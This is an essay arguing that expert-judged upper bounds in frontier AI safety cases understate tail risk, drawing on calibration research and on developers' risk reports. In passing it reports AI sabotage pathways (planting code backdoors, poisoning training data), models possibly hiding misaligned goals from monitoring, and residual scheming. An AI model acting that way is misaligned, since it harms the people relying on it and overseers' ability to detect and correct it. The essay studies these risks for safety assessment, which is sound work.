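# Why expert worst-case bounds understate the tails in AI safety cases

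## Safety cases and the upper bounds they contain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and military aircraft have written them for decades. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have been adopting the practice since 2024.

Every safety case states or implies an upper bound on harm, which is a level or probability of harm that the system will not exceed if the argument is right. An engineer who bounds the load on a bridge can use load tests and records of thousands of earlier bridges. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so the bound rests largely on expert judgement. Experts have a poor history of setting such bounds. In psychology experiments, engineering, finance and forecasting, outcomes have fallen outside limits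 stated with 98% or 99% confidence far more often than once or twice in a hundred.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, a scope, an argument and evidence, and sketches what each might look like for a chatbot open to anyone with a free account.

The objective in their sketch is that the system poses no unacceptable risk, where "unacceptable" means a probability of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. It also includes a margin for improvement, such as a year of better prompting and better surrounding software. Once the model improves beyond that margin, the developer has to write a new case. The argument, known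 as an inability argument, is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it falls short of a list of dangerous capabilities called "red lines". The evidence consists of test results, reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, forecasts of later improvement, and experts' views on where the red lines should go.

Tests can show that a model has not reached a red line, but only the last item on the list, the experts' opinion, connects that red line to the figure of one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

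In a safety case, a developer has to explain why the standards it met and the tests it ran imply an acceptable outcome. Listing them only describes a process. The starting presumption is that the system is unsafe.

Safety cases began in Britain, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the nuclear industry. Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant following design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s undermined that approach, because a company could obey every rule without examining whether its plant was safe. British regulations have required safety cases for offshore installations since 1992, and the practice has spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars. Most practitioners think safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence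 on whether they reduce accidents. Critics have long complained that a weak case gives false assurance because reviewers struggle to spot the weakness.

### What a 99% bound promises

Suppose a company lets an AI agent order its supplies and asks an expert how much a single faulty order could cost. Imagine 1,000 faulty orders ranked from least to most expensive, with the 990th costing $10 million. Then $10 million is the 99% quantile of the loss, the value that 99% of losses do not exceed, and an expert who names that figure has given a correct 99% bound. Each of the ten more expensive orders is an exceedance, an outcome worse than the bound. An exceedance does not make the bound wrong, because losses exceed a correct 99% bound 1% of the time.

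The expert never sees the ranked list, and comparing one bound with one outcome provides little evidence about whether the expert sets bounds well, so checking requires many bounds. If the expert gives 99% bounds on 100 unrelated quantities, about one true value should exceed its bound. Calibration is this agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. Two or three exceedances could easily be bad luck, but a well-calibrated expert would see five or more in only about one in 300 such sets, so five is strong evidence that the bounds are too low.

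Even a correct bound gives no information about the size of the losses beyond it, so two experts could agree on the bound and disagree completely about those losses. Suppose losses follow the bell-shaped normal curve around an average of $5 million, with a 99% bound of $10 million. The probability that an order loses more than $20 million is then below one in a hundred billion. Suppose instead that the 99% bound is still $10 million, but doubling the size of a loss only halves the chance of exceeding it. Then one order in 200 loses more than $20 million, and one in 1,000 loses more than $100 million. Losses of this second sort have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more likely than under the normal curve.

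### Three things people call the "worst case"

Suppose the purchasing agent draws on an account that holds $200 million and has no credit, so the physical maximum loss is $200 million. The 99% quantile of the loss is $10 million. When asked to write down the worst thing that could happen, the company's risk team described a duplicated shipment costing $6 million.

People call all of these figures "worst case", but they offer very different protection. The maximum holds as long as the account limit does. The quantile fails at a known rate if the expert is calibrated. The duplicated shipment has no failure rate attached, because it depends on who was in the room and what they thought of. Physical maxima are rarely much use for frontier AI, where the only firm ceiling on deaths may be the number of people alive. That leaves quantiles and imagined scenarios, and readers can easily mistake a bound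 based on an imagined scenario for a quantile.

A bound can also limit either the size of the harm or its probability. "The loss will stay under $10 million, with 99% confidence" fixes the probability and bounds the size. "The chance of a loss above $10 million is at most 1%" fixes the size and bounds the probability. Both sentences describe the same point on the purchasing agent's loss curve, and given enough time, an auditor could check either by counting losses. The objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues bounds a probability, with the size fixed at 1,000 deaths, and counting cannot realistically check it. If the true rate were one in 10,000 a year, a thousand times what the objective allows, there would still be a 99% chance of a century without such an event. A clean record is therefore almost no evidence for a bound that low, and support for it has to come from the safety case's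 argument.

### What developers have put in writing

Researchers are developing quantitative models of AI harm and methods for assigning confidence to a whole safety case, but AI developers state their own conclusions about catastrophic risk mostly in words rather than numbers.

In October 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a practice version of the case that its policy would require once models became more capable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) deliberately avoids the term "safety case" because it describes the existing level of risk and does not argue that the company has met a level set in advance. It judges that Claude Opus 4 poses a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The full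 report (Anthropic, 2025) gives no precise probability because its authors did not think anyone understood the routes to harm well enough for them to agree on one.

The verdict rests on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across conversations. The authors then examined nine specific pathways, including planting backdoors in code and poisoning the training data of future models, and judged how far the general claims and the company's monitoring covered each one. They acknowledged that they were not highly confident that their tests had brought out the model's full ability to sabotage.

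Anthropic's staff made these judgements, and two groups reviewed them: an internal stress-testing team and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) endorses the verdict but lists three significant and nine minor issues. One of the significant issues was that a model might be able to hide a misaligned goal, one its developer did not intend, without writing out its reasoning. METR thought the report might therefore be overconfident about the reliability of monitoring. In the summary, METR agrees that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is "low", but in the assessment, when discussing internal use, it calls the risk "very low".

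Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research and development "very low", and the risk of helping people make known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons of that kind, the rating was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August, the company raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reader cannot tell from these labels whether the estimate rose by a fifth or by a factor of ten.

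In the February document, Anthropic gives priority to forms of sabotage that could greatly raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and offers a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example of "greatly". It rates the probability of such an increase only in words, as low. These ratings still serve as an upper bound, because Anthropic concludes, taking these ratings into account, that its development and deployment of AI pass a cost-benefit test for society. That conclusion requires the risk to be below some level, which nobody has stated.

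Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is structured more formally. It breaks the expected harm from misalignment into terms and multiplies them. The terms are roughly how likely a kind of misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the company is to miss it or fail to stop it. Their values are given in words. Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is "very unlikely", and if it did exist, catastrophic harm from it would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader could reasonably take these phrases to mean 1% and 70%, which leaves a 0.3% chance of unmitigated misalignment. Another could reasonably take them to mean 10% and 55%, which leaves a 4.5% chance, fifteen times as high.

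The same report includes the claim that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that little risk lies outside the eight pathways it examines. The support for this is essentially that Anthropic's staff thought carefully about how misalignment could do harm. This is the kind of worst case built from imagined scenarios, and the rest of the calculation depends on it because the product has no term for a pathway that nobody listed.

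Outside review of these reports has been uneven. METR (2026) concluded in May that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research and development, and criticised the rigour of the analysis. For the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the text. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. METR drew on extensive non-public data for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

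OpenAI states its bound on risk as a condition for deployment. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Leadership therefore decides how much risk can remain under this bound.

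In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI concedes that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match because each new level of capability brings new complexity. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, adds a required review each time a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release. It also reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. How much harm a model could do in those 35 seconds, or before anyone gives the order, has to be estimated separately. OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors, and its *Our first phase of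 embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Regulation does not require a number either. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to estimating the probability and severity of systemic risks themselves, and they can express the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. The estimate may also be purely qualitative, so a developer can describe a risk as "moderate" instead of giving a full distribution with a 99% quantile that someone could later score.

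### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, think that AI developers have adopted the form of the safety case without its methods. Advocates justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if none of the techniques that made safety cases useful in those industries carries over to AI.

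Feakins and colleagues object mainly to when AI safety cases are written. In established industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is decommissioned. The AI literature mostly treats it as a document for the deployment decision, written after training, in which the developer argues that the model is safe because testing found no serious problem. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of engineering choices made throughout development. Tests, such as firing birds at the engines, are one step among many.

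Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the reasoning of AI safety cases. One published template cites evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but gives no argument for why that evidence is enough. Hazard analysis, the systematic search for things that could cause harm, is inconsistent. Some safety cases count only catastrophes, defined as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, so it is unclear whether a model with badly specified goals is a hazard before the harm reaches that scale. Conventional practice also requires a named risk owner to document and accept the residual risk, which is whatever remains after every reasonable measure. Feakins and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Apollo Research used a training method to cut scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. Under conventional practice, a risk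 owner would have to accept the risk from the scheming that remained.

Part of this criticism is already outdated. Anthropic now plans a risk report every three to six months and covers models that it runs only internally, and OpenAI's September guidelines apply during training. The point about hazards has held up better, because a bound covers only the hazards on the list, and a reader who accepts that threat modeling is sufficient has to trust that the list is complete.

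Better assurance practice would not supply the missing number, though. British safety law asks operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", so they may stop once the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Weighing cost against benefit requires an estimate of probability, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that when the harm is the end of humanity, even a negligible probability seems to dominate the calculation. They also expect many of their own field's quantitative methods to work poorly for AI. The top-level goal in their worked example is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and they attach no probability to it.

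## How people set a 99% bound and how often it fails

AI developers rarely state a 99% bound, so nobody can count how often theirs fail. Researchers have counted such failures among students, engineers, physicists and finance chiefs. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) report in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* that 20% to 45% of true values typically fall outside ranges stated with 98% confidence, whether experts or lay people set them. Psychologists call this overprecision, meaning that people state ranges too narrow for what they know.

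To give a 98% range, a person names a low value that they think the truth has a 1% chance of falling below and a high value that they think it has a 1% chance of exceeding. The high value is therefore a 99% bound. The surprise index is the share of true values that fall outside the person's ranges, which is 2% if the person is well calibrated.

### How a person arrives at a bound

An expert setting a 99% bound on the cost of a faulty order by the purchasing agent probably starts with a typical loss, raises it until it feels high enough, compares it with the few bad orders that come to mind, and stops before the figure gets too large for the finance department to use. Psychologists have blamed each of these steps for making the bound too low, but the evidence is better for some than for others.

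Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people set bounds too close to their best guess because they use it as an anchor and do not move far enough away from it. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early experiments, point out that the theory also implies underconfidence when the experimenter names a value and asks how likely the truth is to exceed it. People would naturally start at 50% and stay too close to it. Tversky and Kahneman had data that fitted this prediction, but the psychologist Gordon Pitz asked the same kind of question and found overconfidence.

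Pitz's own explanation was limited memory. Suppose the expert recalls *n* past cases, all produced by the same process as the next one, and uses the worst of them as the bound. The next case is equally likely to hold any rank among the *n* + 1, so it exceeds the bound with probability 1/(*n* + 1). That is 9% with ten remembered cases and 1% with 99. A range from the lowest remembered case to the highest misses twice as often, so people would miss 40% of the time if they remembered four cases and 20% if they remembered nine. These rates are close to what the experiments find, although the match could be a coincidence.

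Pitz suggested that people judge their uncertainty by how many ways they can think of to reach an answer, and so should do better on subjects they know well. He asked people to divide the possible values of a quantity into three equally likely parts. The middle part should contain the true value 33% of the time. It contained the true value 23% of the time for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people.

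Poor memory cannot be the whole explanation, because people also ignore data that is in front of them. In a 1973 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, Brown gave 31 people extensive historical data on 14 quantities. To estimate the consumer price index for December 1970, for example, they had every quarterly figure from March 1962 to June 1970. Even so, 42% of the true values fell outside their 98% ranges. On 11 of the 14 questions, a range from the lowest to the highest historical figure would have contained the true value.

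*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) examines the last step, stopping while the figure is still useful. In earlier work, Yaniv and Foster showed people two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and told them the correct answer was 159. Although only the second range contained the answer, 90% preferred the first. Yaniv and Foster think that people who give estimates have learned to expect this reaction. A listener can tell at once whether a range is informative, but finds out only later, if ever, whether it was right.

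In a 1997 study, three groups of about 44 people each answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group picked an interval from preset scales, such as decades or centuries, as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. The second gave 95% ranges, and the third wrote down a best guess and a margin of error. The ranges contained the truth 55% of the time in the first group, 43% in the second and 45% in the third. Most of the first group's lead came from a scale so coarse that it could not miss. The 95% ranges were not significantly wider than the others, although only the second group had to be almost certain.

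This result is also evidence against anchoring. Writing down a best guess first should strengthen the anchor, but the third group's ranges did no worse than the second's. The third group was not aiming at 95%, however.

Nobody in the second group was well calibrated. To capture 95% of the answers, the best-calibrated person would have had to make every range five times as wide, and the typical person would have had to make them 17 times as wide. If the errors had followed a normal curve, ranges about three and a half times as wide would have been enough. In 5.5% of cases, the true answer was more than ten range-widths from the middle of the range.

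The ranges did carry some information, because people gave wider ranges on questions where their errors were larger. An expert's bounds can therefore be far too low and still rank the risks in roughly the right order.

Good evidence suggests that people give a range whose width feels comfortable, whatever confidence level they are asked for. It is more of a guess that they do this to please a listener, since the participants were filling in a questionnaire and had no one to please. People who write safety cases do have an audience, which can see immediately whether a bound is low enough to permit a release but may never learn whether it was correct.

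### The record

The best-known experiment is in Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which circulated as a draft from 1969 and appeared in print in 1982. Their subjects were students taking courses at Harvard Business School, who all knew the basics of decision analysis. In the first round, each student gave limits for a set of uncertain quantities, and Alpert and Raiffa varied their description of the limits.

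| Limits the students gave | Misses if calibrated | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% points | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% points | 0.2% | 40% |
| "Minimum" and "maximum" possible values | None | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values | Not defined | 38% |

Limits that students set to fail once in 500 times failed about as often as limits that other students set to fail once in 50. The "maximum possible value" was no safer than the 99% point. Yaniv and Foster later also found that the confidence level in the question has little effect on the answer. In a safety case, replacing "99%" with "99.9%" or "worst case" may therefore change the claim without changing the expert's bound.

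Alpert and Raiffa then tried feedback. Further groups answered ten questions, received a long report showing that their limits were much too narrow, were urged to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", and answered ten more. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, misses fell from 39% to 23% in two of the groups combined, and from 21% to 9% in a group that included students from outside the business school. Even after feedback, people still missed at least four times as often as they should have.

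Asking only for the middle of the distribution and calculating the tails from it did not help either. Alpert and Raiffa took some students' 25%, 50% and 75% points, fitted a smooth curve through them and read the extreme limits off the curve. The calculated limits failed as often as the students' own, because the students' 25% to 75% ranges were also too narrow. Those ranges should have held half of the true values but held about a third.

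In another experiment, 37 graduate students answered 55 questions, and the researchers urged them to check that their middle ranges captured half of the probability. Most of those who made the check narrowed their ranges. The true answer fell outside their 98% limits 47% of the time.

These were students answering questions outside their field, so a lack of expertise could explain the results. In the 1970s, Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven prominent geotechnical engineers, who specialize in how soil behaves under load, to predict the height at which an embankment built on clay would fail and to give a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained the actual height.

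If the seven predictions had been independent, the probability of all seven missing would have been one in 128. But they all concerned the same embankment, and anything unusual about its clay would have affected all seven, so this is closer to one test than to seven. Likewise, when a panel of experts judges a single AI model, something that none of them knows about the model can make all their bounds wrong together. Engineers still regard overconfidence as a current problem. The *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023), a survey of risk analysis for large engineering works, lists systematic overconfidence among the errors experts make when they report uncertainty.

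Physicists also understate their errors, even though they have instruments and formal methods of error analysis. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) reviewed past measurements of quantities such as the speed of light. They counted how often a new result differed from the old one by more than 2.3 times the standard deviation (a measure of spread) reported with the old result. Under a normal curve, this should happen 2% of the time. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter's summary, it happened between about 10% and 40% of the time, depending on the constant.

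In 1912 Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching drops of oil fall through air. Fifteen years later his figure turned out to be wrong by 0.6%, which was three times the standard deviation he had reported. If errors followed a normal distribution, one that large would occur about once in 370 measurements. He had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air, and repeating the measurement could not have revealed the mistake because he used the same value every time.

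Agreement between laboratories is not much protection either. Before 1973, physicists made six measurements of how much certain particle decays violate a symmetry between matter and antimatter, and the results agreed reasonably well. More accurate measurements since then have differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and Henrion and Fischhoff report that nobody has found an explanation in how the experiments were done. Errors in scientific measurement have heavier tails than a normal curve, so the truth is more likely to lie far beyond a bound than a normal curve would predict.

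The largest body of evidence from working professionals concerns the stock market. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) draws on Duke University's quarterly survey of American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, from June 2001 to March 2011. The executives predicted the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the following year. They also gave a low figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would be below it, and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would be above it. The actual return fell inside this 80% range in 36.3% of the 13,346 forecasts.

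The number of forecasts overstates the evidence, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, and the whole survey covers about ten years of one index, including the crash of 2008. One bad year could produce thousands of misses. The width of the ranges is better evidence because it depends much less on what the market did in that decade. The executives' average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of historical one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range wider than that. Even in the calmest quarters of the survey, the ranges contained the actual return just 59% of the time.

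When markets were turbulent, the executives lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not by enough, and the outcome fell outside their ranges most often in those periods. The executives who were most overprecise about the market also tended to be overprecise about their own companies' projects, which they presumably knew better than anyone else. The executives' ten-year forecasts were somewhat better, but still too narrow.

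### Is the question to blame?

Some critics think that researchers produce much of this overprecision by asking for ranges. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* (Moore and Schatz, 2020) lists the two most common complaints, which are that people find confidence intervals too hard to understand and don't naturally think about confidence in that form.

The best support for this objection comes from a 1975 experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues. Groups of seven to nine students assessed 20 uncertain quantities. One group gave limits in the usual way, and 34% of the true values fell outside their 98% ranges. Instead of asking another group for limits, the experimenters named five values for each quantity, and the students gave a probability for each value, such as the chance that Canada's population in 1973 exceeded 25 million. Only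 5% of the true values fell outside the 98% ranges implied by these answers. Asking for odds instead of probabilities also gave 5%, but asking for odds on a logarithmic scale gave 20%.

Changing the question removed most of the error in that experiment, but the groups were tiny and the new question contained a hint. Asking about five sensibly chosen values, such as 25 million Canadians, shows people roughly what the answer is, and nobody can give that kind of hint to someone writing an AI safety case.

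Other experiments have had mixed results. Pitz, like Seaver and colleagues, found that people were worse calibrated when they gave ranges. But among nine weather forecasters predicting the next day's high temperature, the five who chose ranges to match a given probability were better calibrated than the four who gave probabilities for ranges of a fixed width.

People can also be overprecise when they aren't asked for a range. In the first of three studies by Moore and Schatz, 446 people guessed the weights of strangers from photographs and then stated the probability that each guess was within ten pounds of the truth. On average they said 66%, but they were right 36% of the time. In the second study, people gave 50% ranges for strangers' weights and for numbered balls drawn from a bingo cage. These ranges were too wide, containing the truth 69% and 66% of the time.

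If people give a range that feels comfortable and largely ignore the percentage they were asked for, their ranges could be too wide at 50% and much too narrow at 98%. Such a range might contain the truth about half the time, which is about right if the researcher asked for 50% and far too low if the researcher asked for 98%. This cannot be the full explanation, because Alpert and Raiffa's students gave ranges that were too narrow even at 50%. However, those students had to give several limits for the same quantity, so their 50% range had to fit inside the wider one. If the explanation is even partly right, the gap between people's stated confidence and how often their ranges contain the truth grows as the stated confidence rises, and it is largest at the levels a safety case needs.

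Pitz also tested whether people believe their narrow ranges or only have trouble expressing what they believe. He had six people divide quantities into three equally likely parts and, a few days later, choose between bets based on their own divisions. Someone who thought the three parts equally likely would have had no preference. The six strongly preferred to bet on the middle part, although their middle parts were already too narrow. Six people is a small sample, but their choices suggest that they were overconfident in what they believed and not only in how they answered.

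Some safety cases already avoid the range format. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues instead bounds a probability, which is the form of question that worked best for Seaver and colleagues. But the experiment by Seaver and colleagues could only check probabilities of a few per cent or more. 180 answers can begin to reveal the error when a student says 1% and the truth is 3%, but no experiment of this sort could check a figure as low as the one in the sketch.

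### Forecasters who are well calibrated

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. In two experiments by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, forecasters gave ranges for the next day's high temperature that should have missed 25% of the time, and they missed 27% and 21% of the time. Lichtenstein and colleagues observe that these 75% ranges missed less often than the 98% ranges given by most of Alpert and Raiffa's students. Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute the forecasters' calibration to rapid feedback and experience with many similar events.

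The skill does not seem to extend far beyond the familiar task. Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein had 28 participants, also weather forecasters, predict average temperatures up to five days ahead and total rainfall over five days. Lichtenstein and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the outcomes fell outside the 98% ranges implied by the group's answers, a rate no better than that of many of the student groups.

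Expert bridge players are another well-calibrated group. In contract bridge, the side that wins the bidding commits to taking a certain number of tricks. In a 1987 study, Gideon Keren asked players to estimate, after the bidding, the probability that this side would succeed. The experts' estimates closely matched the results. Players learn within minutes whether the side succeeded and then get a new deal, so a serious player sees thousands of outcomes.

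Amateurs also see the outcome of every deal, but they do not become well calibrated. In *Calibration and incentives*, Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022) asked amateur tournament players for the same probabilities. The players were poorly calibrated overall, and rewarding accurate forecasts made no difference. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive players predicted their results before each session and learned their actual results afterwards. They remembered their past performance without bias but still made overconfident predictions.

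Feedback may fail partly because people do not notice how often their ranges miss. In the second study by Moore and Schatz, participants saw the right answer after each estimate and rated how surprised they were. Those who had said they felt confident were more surprised to be wrong, but those who had given narrow ranges were not noticeably more surprised when the truth fell outside them. Memory makes this worse. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which people remembered giving higher probabilities to events that later happened than they actually had. People who misremember their forecasts like this have little reason to widen the next range. Feedback works better when someone else tracks the results. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that telling people about their own performance reduced their overconfidence.

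The accuracy of intelligence analysts is harder to explain. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 1,514 forecasts from almost seven years of reports by a Canadian intelligence unit. The analysts had given each event a probability, such as a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. In 94% of cases, they were on the right side of 50%. Their main fault was too much caution, and a correction fitted to the results turned a stated 75% into 90%. But Mandel and Barnes write that intelligence organisations seldom record how accurate their forecasts are, so systematic scoring is unlikely to explain these analysts' accuracy.

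Mandel and Barnes point to professional norms instead. Forecasts are the analysts' main product, and the analysts do not act on them. A doctor whose patient recovers, by contrast, has little reason to revisit the original prediction. The analysts were more underconfident on hard questions and on questions that mattered more to policy, which is what a norm of caution would produce. The choice of questions may also have improved their scores. The forecasts came from reports the analysts had written, so they could leave out questions they knew nothing about, and the main results exclude the roughly 20% of numerical forecasts whose outcomes were unclear. Including those forecasts made the scores only slightly worse.

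None of this shows that analysts can set a 99% bound. Their scale had nine steps, with nothing between zero and one in ten. An analyst who believed an event had a 1% chance could not say so, and Mandel and Barnes could not have checked whether such forecasts were accurate. When Mandel and Barnes adjusted the forecasts to make them more accurate, a stated one in ten became zero. That does little harm to the average score of political forecasts, but a safety case may depend entirely on the difference between zero and 1%. The weather forecasters' good results come from 75% ranges, and expert bridge players rarely bid a contract with a 1% chance of success. The well-calibrated professions have therefore shown their skill almost entirely at moderate probabilities.

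People who write AI safety cases lack most of what these groups have. They get no feedback on catastrophes, and nobody could score their verbal ratings anyway. The cases differ because each new model has different abilities and safeguards. Unlike intelligence analysts, the writers cannot leave out the questions they know least about, because safety often depends on them. They also work for the organisation that will act on the answer. However, they share the analysts' professional interest in being careful, and they could get feedback on smaller predictions, such as how a model will score on next month's tests.

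### From a two-sided range to an upper bound

Most of the experiments count misses at both ends of a range, but only misses above the upper limit matter for a safety case. If the misses divide evenly, a surprise index of 20% to 45% means that the true value exceeds the upper limit 10% to 22% of the time, which is 10 to 22 times as often as a 99% bound allows.

Misses need not divide evenly between the low and high ends of a range, and the surprise index alone doesn't show how they divide. In Staël von Holstein's weather study, 25% of outcomes fell below a point that should have had 7% below it, and 25% fell above a point that should have had 21% above it. The forecasters' upper limits were nearly right, but their lower limits were badly wrong.

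How often an overprecise expert's upper 99% bound fails depends heavily on whether the best guess is too high or too low. Suppose the expert's uncertainty should follow a normal curve, but the expert's range is half as wide as it should be. If the best guess is at the center of the correct curve, the bound fails 12% of the time. If the guess is too low by half of the correct standard deviation, the bound fails 25% of the time. If the guess is too high by one full standard deviation, the bound fails only 1.5% of the time, which is close to the intended 1% even though the range is still too narrow.

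Something like this seems to have happened in one of the few studies of a one-sided limit set by professionals. Industrial hygienists, who assess workplace hazards, estimated individual workers' exposure to chemicals in a plant. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that the hygienists' estimates of the 90% point were reasonably accurate, but that they substantially overestimated the median, the level that half of the workers exceed. Their estimates of the two points were therefore too close together, which is overprecision again, but the 90% point was still about right because the high median offset the narrow spread.

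A cautious best guess can thus protect an upper bound from overprecision, but it is unclear whether AI developers guess cautiously. The analysts Mandel and Barnes studied became more cautious when more was at stake, and safety staff may do the same. The wish to be informative works against caution, and more strongly for an upper bound than for a range, because people can narrow a range from either end but can make an upper bound more informative only by lowering it. A developer that needs a low figure before it can release a model has a further reason to lower the bound.

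## Why uncertainty about the spread makes tails heavier

An expert's range may be about right on one question and a fifth of the right width on the next, and nobody can tell in advance which ranges are too narrow. If every range were half as wide as it should be, doubling them all would give bounds that fail about as often as stated, but no single multiplier works when the shortfall varies between questions. This uncertainty about the spread, meaning the standard deviation, changes the shape of the distribution as well as its width. Even if each error comes from a normal distribution, the errors as a whole have a heavy tail.

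### Errors in the spread do not cancel out

Suppose again that the purchasing agent's faulty orders cost $5 million on average. An expert believes the losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $2.15 million, and so puts the 99% bound at $10 million, 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The expert's estimate of the standard deviation is unbiased, but the true value is equally likely to be 50% larger or 50% smaller.

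If the true spread is 50% larger than the expert estimated, 6% of losses exceed the bound. If it is 50% smaller, about two in a million do. The average is 3%, three times the stated rate, even though the expert's estimate of the spread is right on average. The average rises because a smaller spread can remove only the 1% of losses already beyond the bound, while a larger one can add many times that.

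The imbalance grows further out in the tail. At five stated standard deviations, or about $15.7 million, the expert's curve gives a one in 3.5 million chance of a larger loss. Averaging over the two possible spreads gives a probability of one in 4,700, about 750 times as high.

The 50% in this example is also an estimate with its own error. Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, model several layers of such errors. At each layer, the spread is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed percentage. With five layers of 10% error, values more than three standard deviations above the mean are 2.7 times as likely as under the normal curve, and values more than five above are 146 times as likely. (The paper's captions swap the 10% and 1% cases.) If every layer has the same error, adding layers makes the variance grow without limit. If the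 errors shrink from layer to layer, the tail is still heavier than normal, but this growth is limited. Taleb and Cirillo accept that an analyst has to stop adding layers at some point, but want the analyst to declare that point as a subjective choice.

### The exponential tail

The true spread can take more than two values. In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, Shlyakhter (1994) lets it vary continuously and works out the shape of the tail.

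Let *x* be the true value minus the estimate, divided by the stated standard deviation, and let *t* be the true standard deviation divided by the stated one. An expert who states the spread correctly has *t* = 1, and one who states half the true spread has *t* = 2.

For any given *t*, the error *x* follows a normal curve with standard deviation *t*:

*p*(*x* | *t*) = exp(−*x*²/2*t*²) / (*t*√(2π))

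Nobody knows *t*, so the next step is to average these curves, giving each value of *t* a weight *f*(*t*) that reflects how likely it is:

*p*(*x*) = ∫ *f*(*t*) *p*(*x* | *t*) d*t*

If all the weight is at *t* = 1, the average is the ordinary normal curve. Suppose instead that large values of *t* are possible but become rare in the way that large values on a normal curve do, so that *f*(*t*) falls off as exp(−*t*²/2*u*²). The number *u* sets how badly wrong the stated spread can be. Leaving aside factors that change slowly, each value of *t* now contributes

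exp[−(*x*²/2*t*² + *t*²/2*u*²)]

For a large error *x*, a small *t* makes the first term in the bracket enormous, and a large *t* does the same to the second. Their sum is smallest where *t*² = *u*|*x*|. Both terms then equal |*x*|/2*u*, and values of *t* near that point dominate the average. The tail is therefore roughly

*p*(*x*) ∝ exp(−|*x*|/*u*)

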